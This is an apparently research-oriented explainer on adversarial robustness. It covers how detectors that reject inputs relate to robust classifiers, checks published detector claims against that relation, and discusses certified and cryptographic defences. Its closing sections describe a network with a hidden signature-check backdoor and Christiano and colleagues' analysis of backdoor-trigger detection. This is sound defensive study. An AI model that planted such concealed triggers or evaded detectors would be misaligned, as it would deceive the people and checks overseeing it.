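The same steps explain why the distance halves. The search must reach at least as far as the attacker's change, or it might miss the clean input. The size of the change plus the search radius must not exceed $\epsilon$, or the search might find inputs outside the detector's guarantee. The largest change that meets both conditions is $\epsilon/2$.

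### An example on a line

Let the inputs be numbers, with ordinary distance and $\epsilon = 2$. There are two clean inputs, 0 with label A and 3 with label B. The detector outputs A on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and B on $[2.5, 3.5]$, and rejects everything else.

This detector is robust at both clean inputs. An attacker starting at 0 can get only as far as 2, short of the B region, and one starting at 3 can get only as far as 1, short of the A region. The theorem therefore guarantees a classifier that withstands changes of up to 1.

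Suppose the attacker moves 0 to 0.9. The detector rejects 0.9, so the classifier searches $[-0.1, 1.9]$. The accepted numbers there all lie between $-0.1$ and 0.5 and have label A, so the classifier correctly outputs A.

Now suppose the attacker moves 0 to 1.6, which is more than $\epsilon/2$. The detector still correctly rejects the input. The classifier searches $[0.6, 2.6]$, where the only accepted numbers lie between 2.5 and 2.6, so it outputs B. The detector's rejection does not show which number 1.6 came from, and 1.6 is slightly closer to 3 than to 0.

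The classifier does better here than the theorem guarantees. It still labels 0 correctly after any change smaller than 1.5, because the gap between the two accepted regions is wider than it has to be. The proof's second case arises if the detector also answers B on $[1.8, 1.9]$. The search from 0.9 could then return 1.85 and the wrong label. But the attacker could have fooled this detector by moving 0 directly to 1.85, so the detector is no longer robust at $\epsilon = 2$.

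### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr's Theorem 5 proves the converse, that a classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector whose risk and whose robust risk with detection at distance $\epsilon$ are both at most $\beta$. The detector runs the classifier on $\hat{x}$ and then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, the detector rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

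Let $x$ be a clean input at which the classifier is robust. The classifier labels every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ correctly, so the detector accepts $x$ and gives it the correct label. Suppose the detector also accepted some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ under a wrong label. Then the classifier would give that wrong label to every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. But the halfway point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier labels it correctly, and no such $\hat{x}$ exists.

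On the line, a classifier that answers A below 1.5 and B at or above 1.5 becomes a detector that rejects everything from 0.5 to 2.5. If there were a third clean input at 0.8 with label A, the classifier would label it correctly but the detector would reject it.

The detector in Theorem 5 labels a clean input correctly only if the classifier is robust there, so its accuracy on clean inputs falls to the classifier's *robust* accuracy. With unlimited computing time, the CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier, with robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, would give a detector with 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, but that detector would fail to label 21% of untouched photographs. Theorem 4 doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but Theorem 5 does, so converting a detector into a classifier and back can leave it less accurate on them than it was. In the example with 1,000 photographs,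 the guarantee for clean ones would drop from 930 to 750.

Tramèr states Theorem 5 for any metric, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs, and some metrics don't provide one. Suppose the inputs are words, the distance is the number of letters that differ, and $\epsilon$ is 1. The only word within distance 1/2 of a given word is the word itself, so the constructed detector never rejects anything, and changing one letter may fool it. The theorem holds for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and other $\ell_p$ norms, because the average of two inputs is always halfway between them.

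Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, prove a more general version for such distances in tasks with two labels. They object that the usual definition doesn't count it as an error when a detector rejects a barely changed input. An earlier detector, CCAT, had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection on handwritten digits at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some version changed by no more than 0.02.

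Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction $s$ of the budget. Their detector rejects everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of a point where the classifier's label changes. Its error is at most the classifier's robust risk at distance

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(s+\delta)\,\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

With $s=0$ and $\delta=1/2$, this is Theorem 5. For other values of $s$, the best choice is $\delta=(1-s)/2$, which gives $\epsilon'=(1+s)\epsilon/2$. If the detector has to label every input changed by up to half the budget, the classifier must withstand changes of up to three quarters of the budget. If the detector can't reject any input changed within the budget, the option to reject gains nothing. Chen and colleagues also show that for some data no detector can beat this bound, so the factor of two is the most that rejection can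 guarantee in general.

Since an exhaustive search is infeasible, practical versions of this detector use an ordinary attack, such as projected gradient descent, to look for a differently labelled neighbour. *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes such a detector, which faces the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The search radius in Theorem 5 is then 4/255, or about 0.0157, but they used 0.0055 so that they would reject only about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. Robust accuracy with detection was 57% against their strongest combination of adaptive attacks, compared with 50% when the same kind of classifier rejected inputs it had low confidence in.

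An attack can miss a neighbour with a different label, so this kind of detector may accept an input it should reject. Tramèr points out that a certified classifier makes the safer kind of error. If the detector rejects every input it can't certify, it will reject some inputs needlessly, but it won't accept any that the detector in Theorem 5 would reject.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

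Tramèr compares his first construction to how a receiver corrects errors in a message. An error-correcting code allows only certain strings, called codewords, which differ in enough symbols that a few errors can't turn one into another.

The simplest case is a code with two codewords, 000 and 111, which can detect two errors but correct only one. If the sender transmits 000 and noise flips one digit, the receiver may get 001 and can correct it by choosing the nearest codeword, 000. If noise flips two digits, the receiver may get 011. The receiver can tell that something went wrong because 011 isn't a codeword, but the nearest codeword is now 111, which is not what was sent.

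The same holds for longer codes. If a code can detect any $k$ errors, every two codewords must differ in more than $k$ places. A message with at most $k/2$ errors is then closer to the codeword the sender meant than to any other, so the receiver can recover it. A clean input corresponds to a codeword, and an adversarial example to a garbled message. The input 1.6 on the line is like 011, which is close enough to the wrong codeword that correction fails even though detection succeeds.

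The receiver of a message can search a known list of codewords, but no such list exists for clean photographs. Theorem 4 uses the detector instead. The search can stop at any input the detector accepts, even one that isn't a real photograph, because near a clean input where the detector is robust, every accepted input has the right label. Engineers also design codes so that the receiver can find the nearest codeword quickly, but a trained neural network provides no similarly fast way to find an accepted input.

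### Training data, running time and known limits

Both constructions use the trained detector or classifier without retraining it, and do all their extra computation at test time. They therefore preserve sample complexity. If a certain number of training examples is enough for a detector robust at $\epsilon$, the same examples are enough for a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, with the same bound on its errors.

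An exhaustive search in step 2 is as computationally infeasible as certifying a classifier by brute force. A gradient-based search might find an accepted image much sooner, and the proof's guarantee would still apply to that image's label. If the search found none, it might have missed one, and the classifier would have to guess. Researchers disagree about whether this inefficiency makes the theorem unimportant in practice.

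Theorem 4 gives an explicit procedure for turning a robust detector into a robust classifier. Tramèr stresses that this is more than a proof that a robust classifier exists, which few people doubted because humans easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Anyone with the detector could write the procedure as a program, even if the program would never finish in practice. The theorem therefore offers a way to check published claims about detectors, because each one implies a claim about a classifier.

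Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing time also pass to detectors. In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues proved that for certain tasks, any classifier with risk at most $\alpha$ must have a robust risk of at least $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Suppose a detector for such a task had risk at most $\alpha$ and a robust risk with detection below $\beta$ at distance $2\epsilon$. Theorem 4 would turn it into a classifier that Tsipras and colleagues had shown to be impossible. The trade-off thus applies to detectors at twice the distance. (Tramèr's text gives the distance as $\epsilon/2$ at this point, which doesn't follow from the theorem.)

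In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved a trade-off of this kind without converting a detector into a classifier. For a task with two labels, a classifier that may abstain can become more robust only by doing worse on unaltered inputs, whichever inputs it abstains on.

Tramèr lists two more limits that he expects to carry over to detectors. First, robust learning can take more training examples than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for a synthetic task in 2018. Second, increasing robustness to one type of change can reduce robustness to another. He doesn't spell out the argument for the second, and it isn't immediate, because if the attacker uses one type of change and the search uses the other, the result may lie outside both budgets.

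Limits on robust classifiers that depend on computing time don't extend to detectors. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn a robust classifier. A robust detector for such a task would imply only an inefficient robust classifier, which those results don't rule out.

### Patches and other changes without a suitable distance

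An attacker using an adversarial patch may alter the pixels in one small region of the image as much as they like but must leave the rest alone. *PatchCensor* (2021) therefore defines the allowed changes by patch size instead of an $\ell_p$ distance. Tramèr notes that his theorems don't cover this case, because patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

Suppose the attacker puts a patch of 12 pixels in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search in step 2 then alters 12 pixels in the bottom right corner. Each change is small, but a single rectangular patch covering both corners would have to cover all 1,024 pixels of the image. Robustness to one patch of 24 pixels does not guarantee robustness to changes in two opposite corners. The search may find an image altered in this way that the detector accepts under a wrong label, so the proof's second case fails.

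One could restore the triangle inequality by defining the distance between two images as the number of patches of a given size needed to turn one into the other. Theorem 4 would then apply, but it would turn a detector that withstands two patches into a classifier that withstands one. If the attacker is limited to one patch, half the budget rounds down to zero patches, so the theorem would guarantee only accuracy on clean images.

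Work on patches treats the two tasks separately. *CrossCert* (2024) defines certified detection and certified recovery as different guarantees. *MRCert* (2026) defines recovery to mean that the system provably gives every patched version of a certified image the same label as the clean image. A researcher who has proved detection for patches still needs a separate proof of recovery.

If the attacker's changes have no size limit, rejecting can help by far more than a factor of two. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study an attacker who changes an image's features, the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. The attacker can move this list as far as they like, but only along a random direction. If the classifier must always answer, there is at least one class where the attacker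 succeeds on almost every input with a probability of nearly one half or more. This is roughly because the labels have to divide up the entire space, so at least one of them gets no more than half of it.

A classifier that may abstain can defeat this attacker. Balcan and colleagues let the classifier answer only if the nearest training example lies within a set distance. In a high-dimensional space, a random line rarely passes close to an example from another class, so the attacker nearly always ends up where the classifier abstains. This works only if the classes are reasonably far apart.

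The result doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the attacker's allowed moves don't correspond to a distance limit. The search in step 2 would have to cover every direction, since the attacker's direction is unknown. A move along one line followed by a move along another can end at a point on neither line. A real attacker who can choose the direction is also much stronger than the one in this model.

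Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, reuse the construction from Theorem 5 in a system that also learns from unlabelled test inputs, and they too note that it depends on bounded changes to the input. The theorem therefore does not apply to the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, who allow any test input. The same is true for Gluch and colleagues, who also limit the computing power of both attacker and defender and judge the defender by how often it flags whole batches of inputs.

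## What published detectors claim, checked against the proof

By Theorem 4, anyone who claims that a detector withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ is also claiming to have a classifier that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$. This makes the claim easier to judge, because researchers have attacked robust classifiers for years and know roughly how good the best ones are. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. For 12 of them, the reported results imply a slow classifier more robust than any known at the time. In an earlier version of his paper, he checked 13 detectors and found the same for 11.

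### From error rates to robust accuracy

Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection. More often they give a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR) at some threshold, along with the classifier's error on clean inputs. Tramèr combines the three:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R(f_{\text{det}})$$

Each rate covers one way an input can fail, so the share of inputs that fail is at most the sum of the rates. The figures therefore imply that robust accuracy with detection is at least one minus that sum.

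The true figure may be higher, because the sum counts an input twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. This double counting favours the detectors, since it can make their claims look more modest than they are.

The bound holds only if the false negative rate comes from the strongest possible attack. Most papers report the rate for a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr uses that rate to approximate the worst case. He left out papers that report only an AUC, because an AUC covers all thresholds and doesn't give a specific pair of error rates. The 14 detectors are therefore partly a convenience sample.

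The formula also counts every adversarial input that gets past the detector as an error. That is reasonable for an ordinary classifier, which such inputs nearly always fool. But *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that classifiers trained on adversarial images label more than half of such inputs correctly on CIFAR-10, and argues that a system should reject the inputs it would mislabel, whether or not someone has altered them. The formula would overstate the failures of that kind of system, and the system's designers would do better to measure robust accuracy with detection directly.

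### A worked case

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector based on an input's nearest neighbours. At each layer of the network, it finds the clean examples whose activations are closest to the input's and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares these counts with the usual ones for each class. An input is suspicious if its neighbours are unusual for the predicted label but ordinary for another.

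On CIFAR-10, by Tramèr's reading, the detector rejects at most 20% of clean images and misses at most 19% of adversarial ones, for changes of up to 4.0 in $\ell_2$ distance. The classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. The bound is

$$1 - (20\% + 19\% + 5\%) = 56\%$$

Out of 1,000 photographs, at most 200 + 190 + 50 = 440 fail, so at least 560 are safe. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 800 would be safe.

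By Theorem 4, this implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

On MNIST the implied claim is at least 74% at distance 8.9, and we can see a problem with this claim without any theorem. The average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit is well below 8.9, so an attacker allowed to change an image by that much can often replace a picture of a 4 with a real picture of a 9. The detector can't reject the 9 without also rejecting clean images.

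Unlike most designers of the surveyed detectors, Raghuram and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. Their attacker knows the whole classifier but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses. The attack looks for a small change that gives the image more neighbours from the wrong class and fewer from the right one, totalled over all layers.

This differs from attacking the detector's own score, which compares the counts at each layer with what is normal there. The attack also penalises large changes, so it may not use its whole budget, and it always aims for the class the classifier ranked second. A stronger attack would drop these restrictions. Raghuram and colleagues summarise their results mainly with measures that cover many thresholds, so Tramèr converted those results to get the 56%.

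### The survey

Tramèr made 16 comparisons, because two of the detectors appear on two datasets each. The table below gives ten of the comparisons. Besides the detectors already described, it includes those of Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019). It also includes a 2018 detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average after allowing for how much they normally vary. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

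| Detector | Images | Limit $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
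| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

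Only the figures for the detectors of Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues don't imply a breakthrough in robust classification. More typically, the figures for Miller and colleagues' detector imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

Tramèr writes that the 12 detectors imply robustness *far* beyond the best classifiers. Most do, but the gap is only 4 percentage points for Grosse and colleagues' detector and 7 for Feinman and colleagues'. For another ImageNet detector, by Yu and colleagues, it is 2 points (7% against 5%). A slightly better classifier could close these gaps.

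### Why the figures were too high

Tramèr's main explanation is that most detector designers tested only against fixed attacks. Others tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Someone who builds a robust classifier and measures 75% robust accuracy, when the best existing classifiers get 30%, will suspect a mistake. Detector designers had no comparable results to check against, so their numbers didn't look odd.

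Calling all of these figures claims is somewhat unfair. Xu and colleagues wrote that feature squeezing's robustness against adaptive attackers needed further study, so they never said that it had 67% robust accuracy in the worst case. The comparison rules out reading their figure that way, but it doesn't show that they misreported what they measured.

### What the check cannot show

If a detector's figures imply a far better classifier than anyone has built, then either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or the figures are too high. Tramèr thinks the second is much more likely, partly because many of the detectors are simple statistical tests and most simple methods of making classifiers robust have failed. But in his published abstract he says only that the comparison casts "some doubts" on the results. The comparison makes a claim implausible, but to refute it someone still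 has to find the adversarial examples. The doubt also rests on the unproved assumption that unlimited computing time at test time wouldn't by itself produce a much more robust classifier.

The check can identify figures that are too good to be true, but a figure within the range of known classifiers can still be wrong. For example, the detector of Roth and colleagues passes the check, yet Tramèr and three colleagues had already broken it in 2020.

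Tramèr suggests that the check would have warned of the breaks that followed. This is plausible, but attackers had already defeated several of the surveyed detectors, including those of Grosse and colleagues and Feinman and colleagues, before he made the comparison. A fairer test would be to run strong adaptive attacks on the detectors that the check marks as suspicious and that nobody had yet attacked.

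### Which comparisons still hold

All of Tramèr's baselines date from 2022 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a classifier's score if someone finds a better attack on it. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 classifier had 73.7% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and labelled 93.7% of clean images correctly. Tramèr's baseline for this setting comes from a 2021 paper. Among that paper's entries trained without extra real photographs, the best has 64.6% robust accuracy. Part of the gain since then came from training on 300 million synthetic images.

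The leaderboard has hardly changed lately. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust classifiers in this category, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same leader. Either progress has slowed or fewer people are submitting classifiers.

RobustBench tests this category only at 8/255, while the surveyed claims require other distances. The claims can still be compared with its results because a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise when the attacker gets a larger budget, and it can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

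The Mahalanobis detector's figures imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. No listed classifier is that robust, since the best has 73.7% even at the smaller limit of 8/255. Li and colleagues' figures imply 80% at 13/255, which no listed classifier reaches either. Ma and Liu's figures imply 96% at 2/255, but no listed classifier correctly labels more than 95.23% of images even when they are unaltered.

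Roth and colleagues' figures imply at least 66% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The leading classifier now exceeds that bound, with 73.7% at the same distance without rejecting any inputs.

The $\ell_2$ comparisons are harder to update because RobustBench's $\ell_2$ list for CIFAR-10 uses a limit of 0.5, while the figures of Miller and colleagues and Raghuram and colleagues have to be compared with classifiers at 1.45 and 2.0. If researchers mostly train for 0.5, the old baselines of 30% and 10% may be low because few people have tried to make classifiers robust at larger distances, but gaps of 45 points would still be surprising.

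The ImageNet comparisons are the least secure because Tramèr took their baselines from a library of robust classifiers published in 2019. On CIFAR-10, that library's RobustBench entry has 49.25% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than 24 points below the current leader. A similar improvement on ImageNet would close the gaps for Xu and colleagues (13 points) and Yu and colleagues (2 points). It would not close the largest gap, which is for a 2017 detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel whose figures imply 76% against a baseline of 30%.

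The same check applies to newer detectors that report error rates. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier rejects about 5% of clean images and accepts between 51% and 57.5% of adversarial ones at 8/255. The classifier paired with it mislabels 6.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The formula gives a lower bound of 31% to 37% on robust accuracy with detection, which does not imply an unusually robust classifier. Even if the failures overlapped completely, the figure would be no more than about 49%. The leading classifier does much better without a detector, but its designers used a very large network and far more training images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two methods themselves.

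The robust accuracy reported for classifiers also drops under more thorough testing. One RobustBench entry scored 71.3% against AutoAttack, but adding adversarial examples made on a related network lowered its score to 64.2%. If some of the classifier baselines are still too high, the detectors' claims are even less plausible than they seem.

### Certified detectors and certified classifiers

Certified detectors allow a cleaner comparison because weak attacks can't inflate their certified figures. The simplest kind is a certified classifier that rejects any input it can't certify, as in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017).

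Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, instead train a network with an extra output for "rejected". Let $z_k(\hat{x})$ be the network's score for label $k$, $z_y$ its score for the correct label and $z_\bot$ its score for rejection. An ordinary classifier is certified at $x$ if $z_y$ is at least as large as every wrong label's score for every allowed $\hat{x}$. With the extra output, it is enough that

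$$\max\{z_y(\hat{x}),\, z_\bot(\hat{x})\} \ge z_k(\hat{x}) \quad\text{for every } k\neq y \text{ and every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon$$

So the network may label some changed versions of an image correctly and reject others. A network that rejected everything would also meet this condition, so interpreting the result also requires the error on clean images.

They check the condition with interval bound propagation, which avoids trying every change. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take under attack and computes, layer by layer, the range for each unit of the network. If even the least favourable scores in the final ranges meet the condition, the input is certified. The calculation is fast, but the ranges grow wider than necessary at each layer, so it fails to certify some safe inputs.

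Tramèr compared the detector's results with those of a certified classifier from 2020. The detector has 37% certified robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, and the classifier has 39% certified robust accuracy at 4/255. (The detector's published error of 63.63% implies an accuracy closer to 36%.) At twice those distances, the detector has 32% and the classifier has 33%. We would expect such close results if rejecting inputs only doubled the distance a system can withstand. The detector also runs in practical time, unlike the one constructed in Theorem 5.

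Tramèr takes this as support for his view, but only with current techniques and with a reservation. Brute force can certify any robust classifier, so a slow classifier with a much better certificate would not be surprising. Two pairs of numbers are also weak evidence. Both systems use interval bounds during training, so the match may partly reflect the limits of that method.

Those limits are severe. The detector fails to label 55.6% of clean images correctly when trained for 8/255, and 66.4% when trained for 16/255. RobustBench lists the 2020 classifier with 44.7% accuracy on clean images, 32.6% under attack at 8/255 and 32.2% proved, so a tighter proof could add at most 0.4 points. The classifier's accuracy under attack is far below the leader's 73.7% because training a network so that interval bounds can certify it greatly reduces its accuracy.

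In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave the detector several rejection outputs because a single output may be unable to capture every kind of adversarial image. An extra layer could combine several outputs into one, but interval bounds get looser with each layer, so separate outputs are easier to certify.

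Adding more rejection outputs didn't work on its own, because the network used only a few of them. On CIFAR-10, a small network with ten rejection outputs did worse than one with a single rejection output. After Baharlouei and colleagues added a training penalty for idle outputs, certified robust accuracy rose by more than 5% over a single rejection output on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST, for various sizes of change to the input. Certifying the networks with a tighter but slower method added another 1% to 2%.

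For a deeper network at 8/255, they report an error of 60.29%, compared with 63.63% for the earlier detector. The error on clean images is slightly higher, at 56.44% compared with 55.60%. They label the 60.29% and 63.63% as success rates of projected gradient descent. But 63.63% is the *provable* error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues had published, so 60.29% may be a provable error too. If so, the new detector has about 39.7% certified robust accuracy at 8/255, less than a point above the 2020 classifier's 39% at 4/255.

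## Whether computing power separates efficient from inefficient detectors

Theorem 4 shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, but the classifier may take too long to run. A task could therefore still have a fast robust detector even if every robust classifier for it is slow. Tramèr doubts published detectors on the assumption that extra computing time can't add much robustness. If it can, a detector might work well without implying anything surprising about classifiers.

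### Is data the limit, or computation?

Tramèr argues that robust classifiers lack training data more than they lack computation. His theoretical evidence is Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can need extra training examples. In their synthetic task, the learner needs these extra examples however much computation it uses. The task has two classes, each consisting of a central point plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.

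A learner can have enough examples to classify clean inputs accurately but too few to resist an attack. Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 numbers. The centre of class A is a pattern of +1s and −1s that the learner doesn't know, the centre of class B is the reverse pattern, and every number also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner averages its training examples, after reversing the signs of those from class B, and labels a new input A if it correlates positively with the average. With a single training example, this classifier labels more than 99.9% of clean inputs correctly, because it combines weak evidence from all 10,000 numbers. But an attacker who can shift every number by 0.5 fools it almost every time, because the learner's average is mostly noise, which the attacker can also exploit. Averaging ten examples cuts the noise to about a third, and the same attack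 then works less than 1% of the time. More computation wouldn't make up for the missing examples, since a single example contains too little information about the pattern.

Tramèr's practical evidence comes from adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this can reach 100% robust accuracy on the *training* images, which more optimisation can't improve, yet the classifier still fails on many new images. The classifier in Theorem 4 also does its extra computation only after training, which Tramèr presumes helps less than unlimited computation during training.

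This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the proof covers one synthetic task and perfect training accuracy shows only that more of the *same* computation won't help. Computation can sometimes replace data. The synthetic images that helped train RobustBench's leading classifier may be an example. If the image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training photographs, computation produced the gain without any new real data. *Scaling Trends* (2024), a study of language models under attack, finds that larger models need fewer examples for adversarial training but more computation.

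Tramèr doesn't claim to know the answer, but he infers from human vision that some efficient natural process must be robust on photographs. This suggests that a fast robust classifier is possible, though a fast method might not be able to learn one from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

### A task that is too hard for fast detectors as well

In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where computing power is the limiting factor. They used a pseudo-random generator, a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long string. No efficient test can distinguish this string from a truly random one.

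In a simplified version of the idea, every input is one bit that gives the label, followed by a long string. The string comes from the generator in class A and is truly random in class B. An ordinary classifier reads the first bit and is always right, but an attacker who may change a few bits can make it always wrong by flipping that one. The string still determines the right label, because a truly random string is almost never close to one the generator can produce. A classifier with unlimited time could find the label by trying every key, but if the generator is secure, no efficient classifier can use the string to find it.

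Theorem 4 can't extend this kind of hardness to detectors, but a direct argument can for the simplified task. A detector must accept a clean class A input, whose first bit is A and whose string comes from the generator. It must not accept a class B input as A when the first bit has been flipped to A and the string is random. These two inputs differ only in whether the string is generated or random, so a fast detector could quickly tell generated strings from random ones, which is impossible if the generator is secure. Fast detection and fast robust classification are both impossible here, so the task is not an example of a problem with a fast detector but no fast robust classifier.

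### Signatures that are cheap to check and infeasible to forge

Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, use digital signatures. In outline, a defence of this kind works as follows:

1. A trusted source creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
2. The source signs every message, and each clean input consists of a message and its signature.
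3. The detector checks the signature. If it doesn't match the message, the detector rejects the input, and otherwise it labels the message.
4. An attacker who alters the message needs a signature that matches the altered version. Without the secret key, finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The detector needs very little computation, since checking a signature takes a fraction of a second. Its safety depends on limits to the attacker's computing power, because an attacker with unlimited time could find a matching signature for an altered message by trying every possibility. Tramèr cites Garg and colleagues and Bubeck and colleagues for tasks where robust learning is computationally hard, but the signatures make attacking hard rather than learning.

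Theorem 4 gives no useful guarantee for such a detector. Robust risk with detection counts every allowed change, whether or not anyone could find it. If the budget is large enough to fit a new signature, the detector's robust risk is high even though no realistic attacker can beat it. The slow classifier built from it can also return the wrong label, because its exhaustive search may find a forged input.

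A variant of the task, in which the attacker can alter the message but not the signature, isolates the effect of the *defender's* computing power. Suppose the message has 1,000 bits, its label is whether the number of ones is odd or even, and the attacker can flip up to 20 bits. With a good signature scheme, practically no other message that close to the original will match its signature, so the detector catches every change, even by an attacker with unlimited time. Theorem 4 gives a classifier that recovers the label after up to 10 flips by trying nearby messages until one matches. The detector needs only one signature check, but the classifier may have to try about $2.7\times10^{23}$ messages, more than any computer could, because the signature doesn't reveal which bits are wrong.

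The gap in Tramèr's argument is therefore real, at least for artificial tasks. It's much less clear that the gap helps with photographs, because they carry nothing like a signature. Someone who holds a secret has to compute a signature from that secret and every bit of the message, and nothing similar happens when a camera records light. Changing one bit of a message also invalidates its signature, whereas a photograph with slightly different brightness is still a natural photograph. Detectors for natural images have to rely on statistical traces, which an attacker who knows the detector can compute as easily as the defender can.

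A camera could sign its own photographs, but the signature would verify where the file came from, not what it shows. A detector that relied on this signature would reject a harmless cropped copy and accept a genuine photograph of an object that someone had covered with an adversarial patch.

Signatures can also help an attacker who holds the secret key. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, describe a 2022 construction in which a dishonest trainer hides a signature check inside a neural network. The trainer can then turn any input into an adversarial example by embedding a small signature in it. A customer who can only query the network can't detect the check.

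### Fast and slow detectors of backdoor triggers

A hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and an input that activates it is a trigger. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study how well a detector can recognise a trigger when it arrives, with and without limits on the detector's computing time.

Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a detector. The attacker chooses a function $f$ that answers yes or no, and a randomly drawn input becomes the trigger. The attacker then makes a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\eta$ of inputs. The detector receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which it has. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could make the two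 cases look identical.

If the detector has unlimited time, its best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(D\,\eta)\right)$$

$\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". $D$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. The detector can therefore be nearly certain if $\eta$ is much smaller than $1/D$.

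The detector relearns the suspect function. It draws about $1/(5\eta)$ random inputs labeled by that function, few enough that the sample probably contains none on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. It uses this sample to predict the label of the test input. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's label. The prediction method takes exponential time.

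For functions that circuits of polynomial size can compute, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker's backdoor changes the answer on just one of $2^n$ inputs, and with $\eta$ that small, the detector with unlimited computing power still wins almost every time.

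Efficient detectors can still work on simpler functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. For random inputs, Christiano and colleagues' detector counts the tests the tree applied and rejects the input if there were too many.

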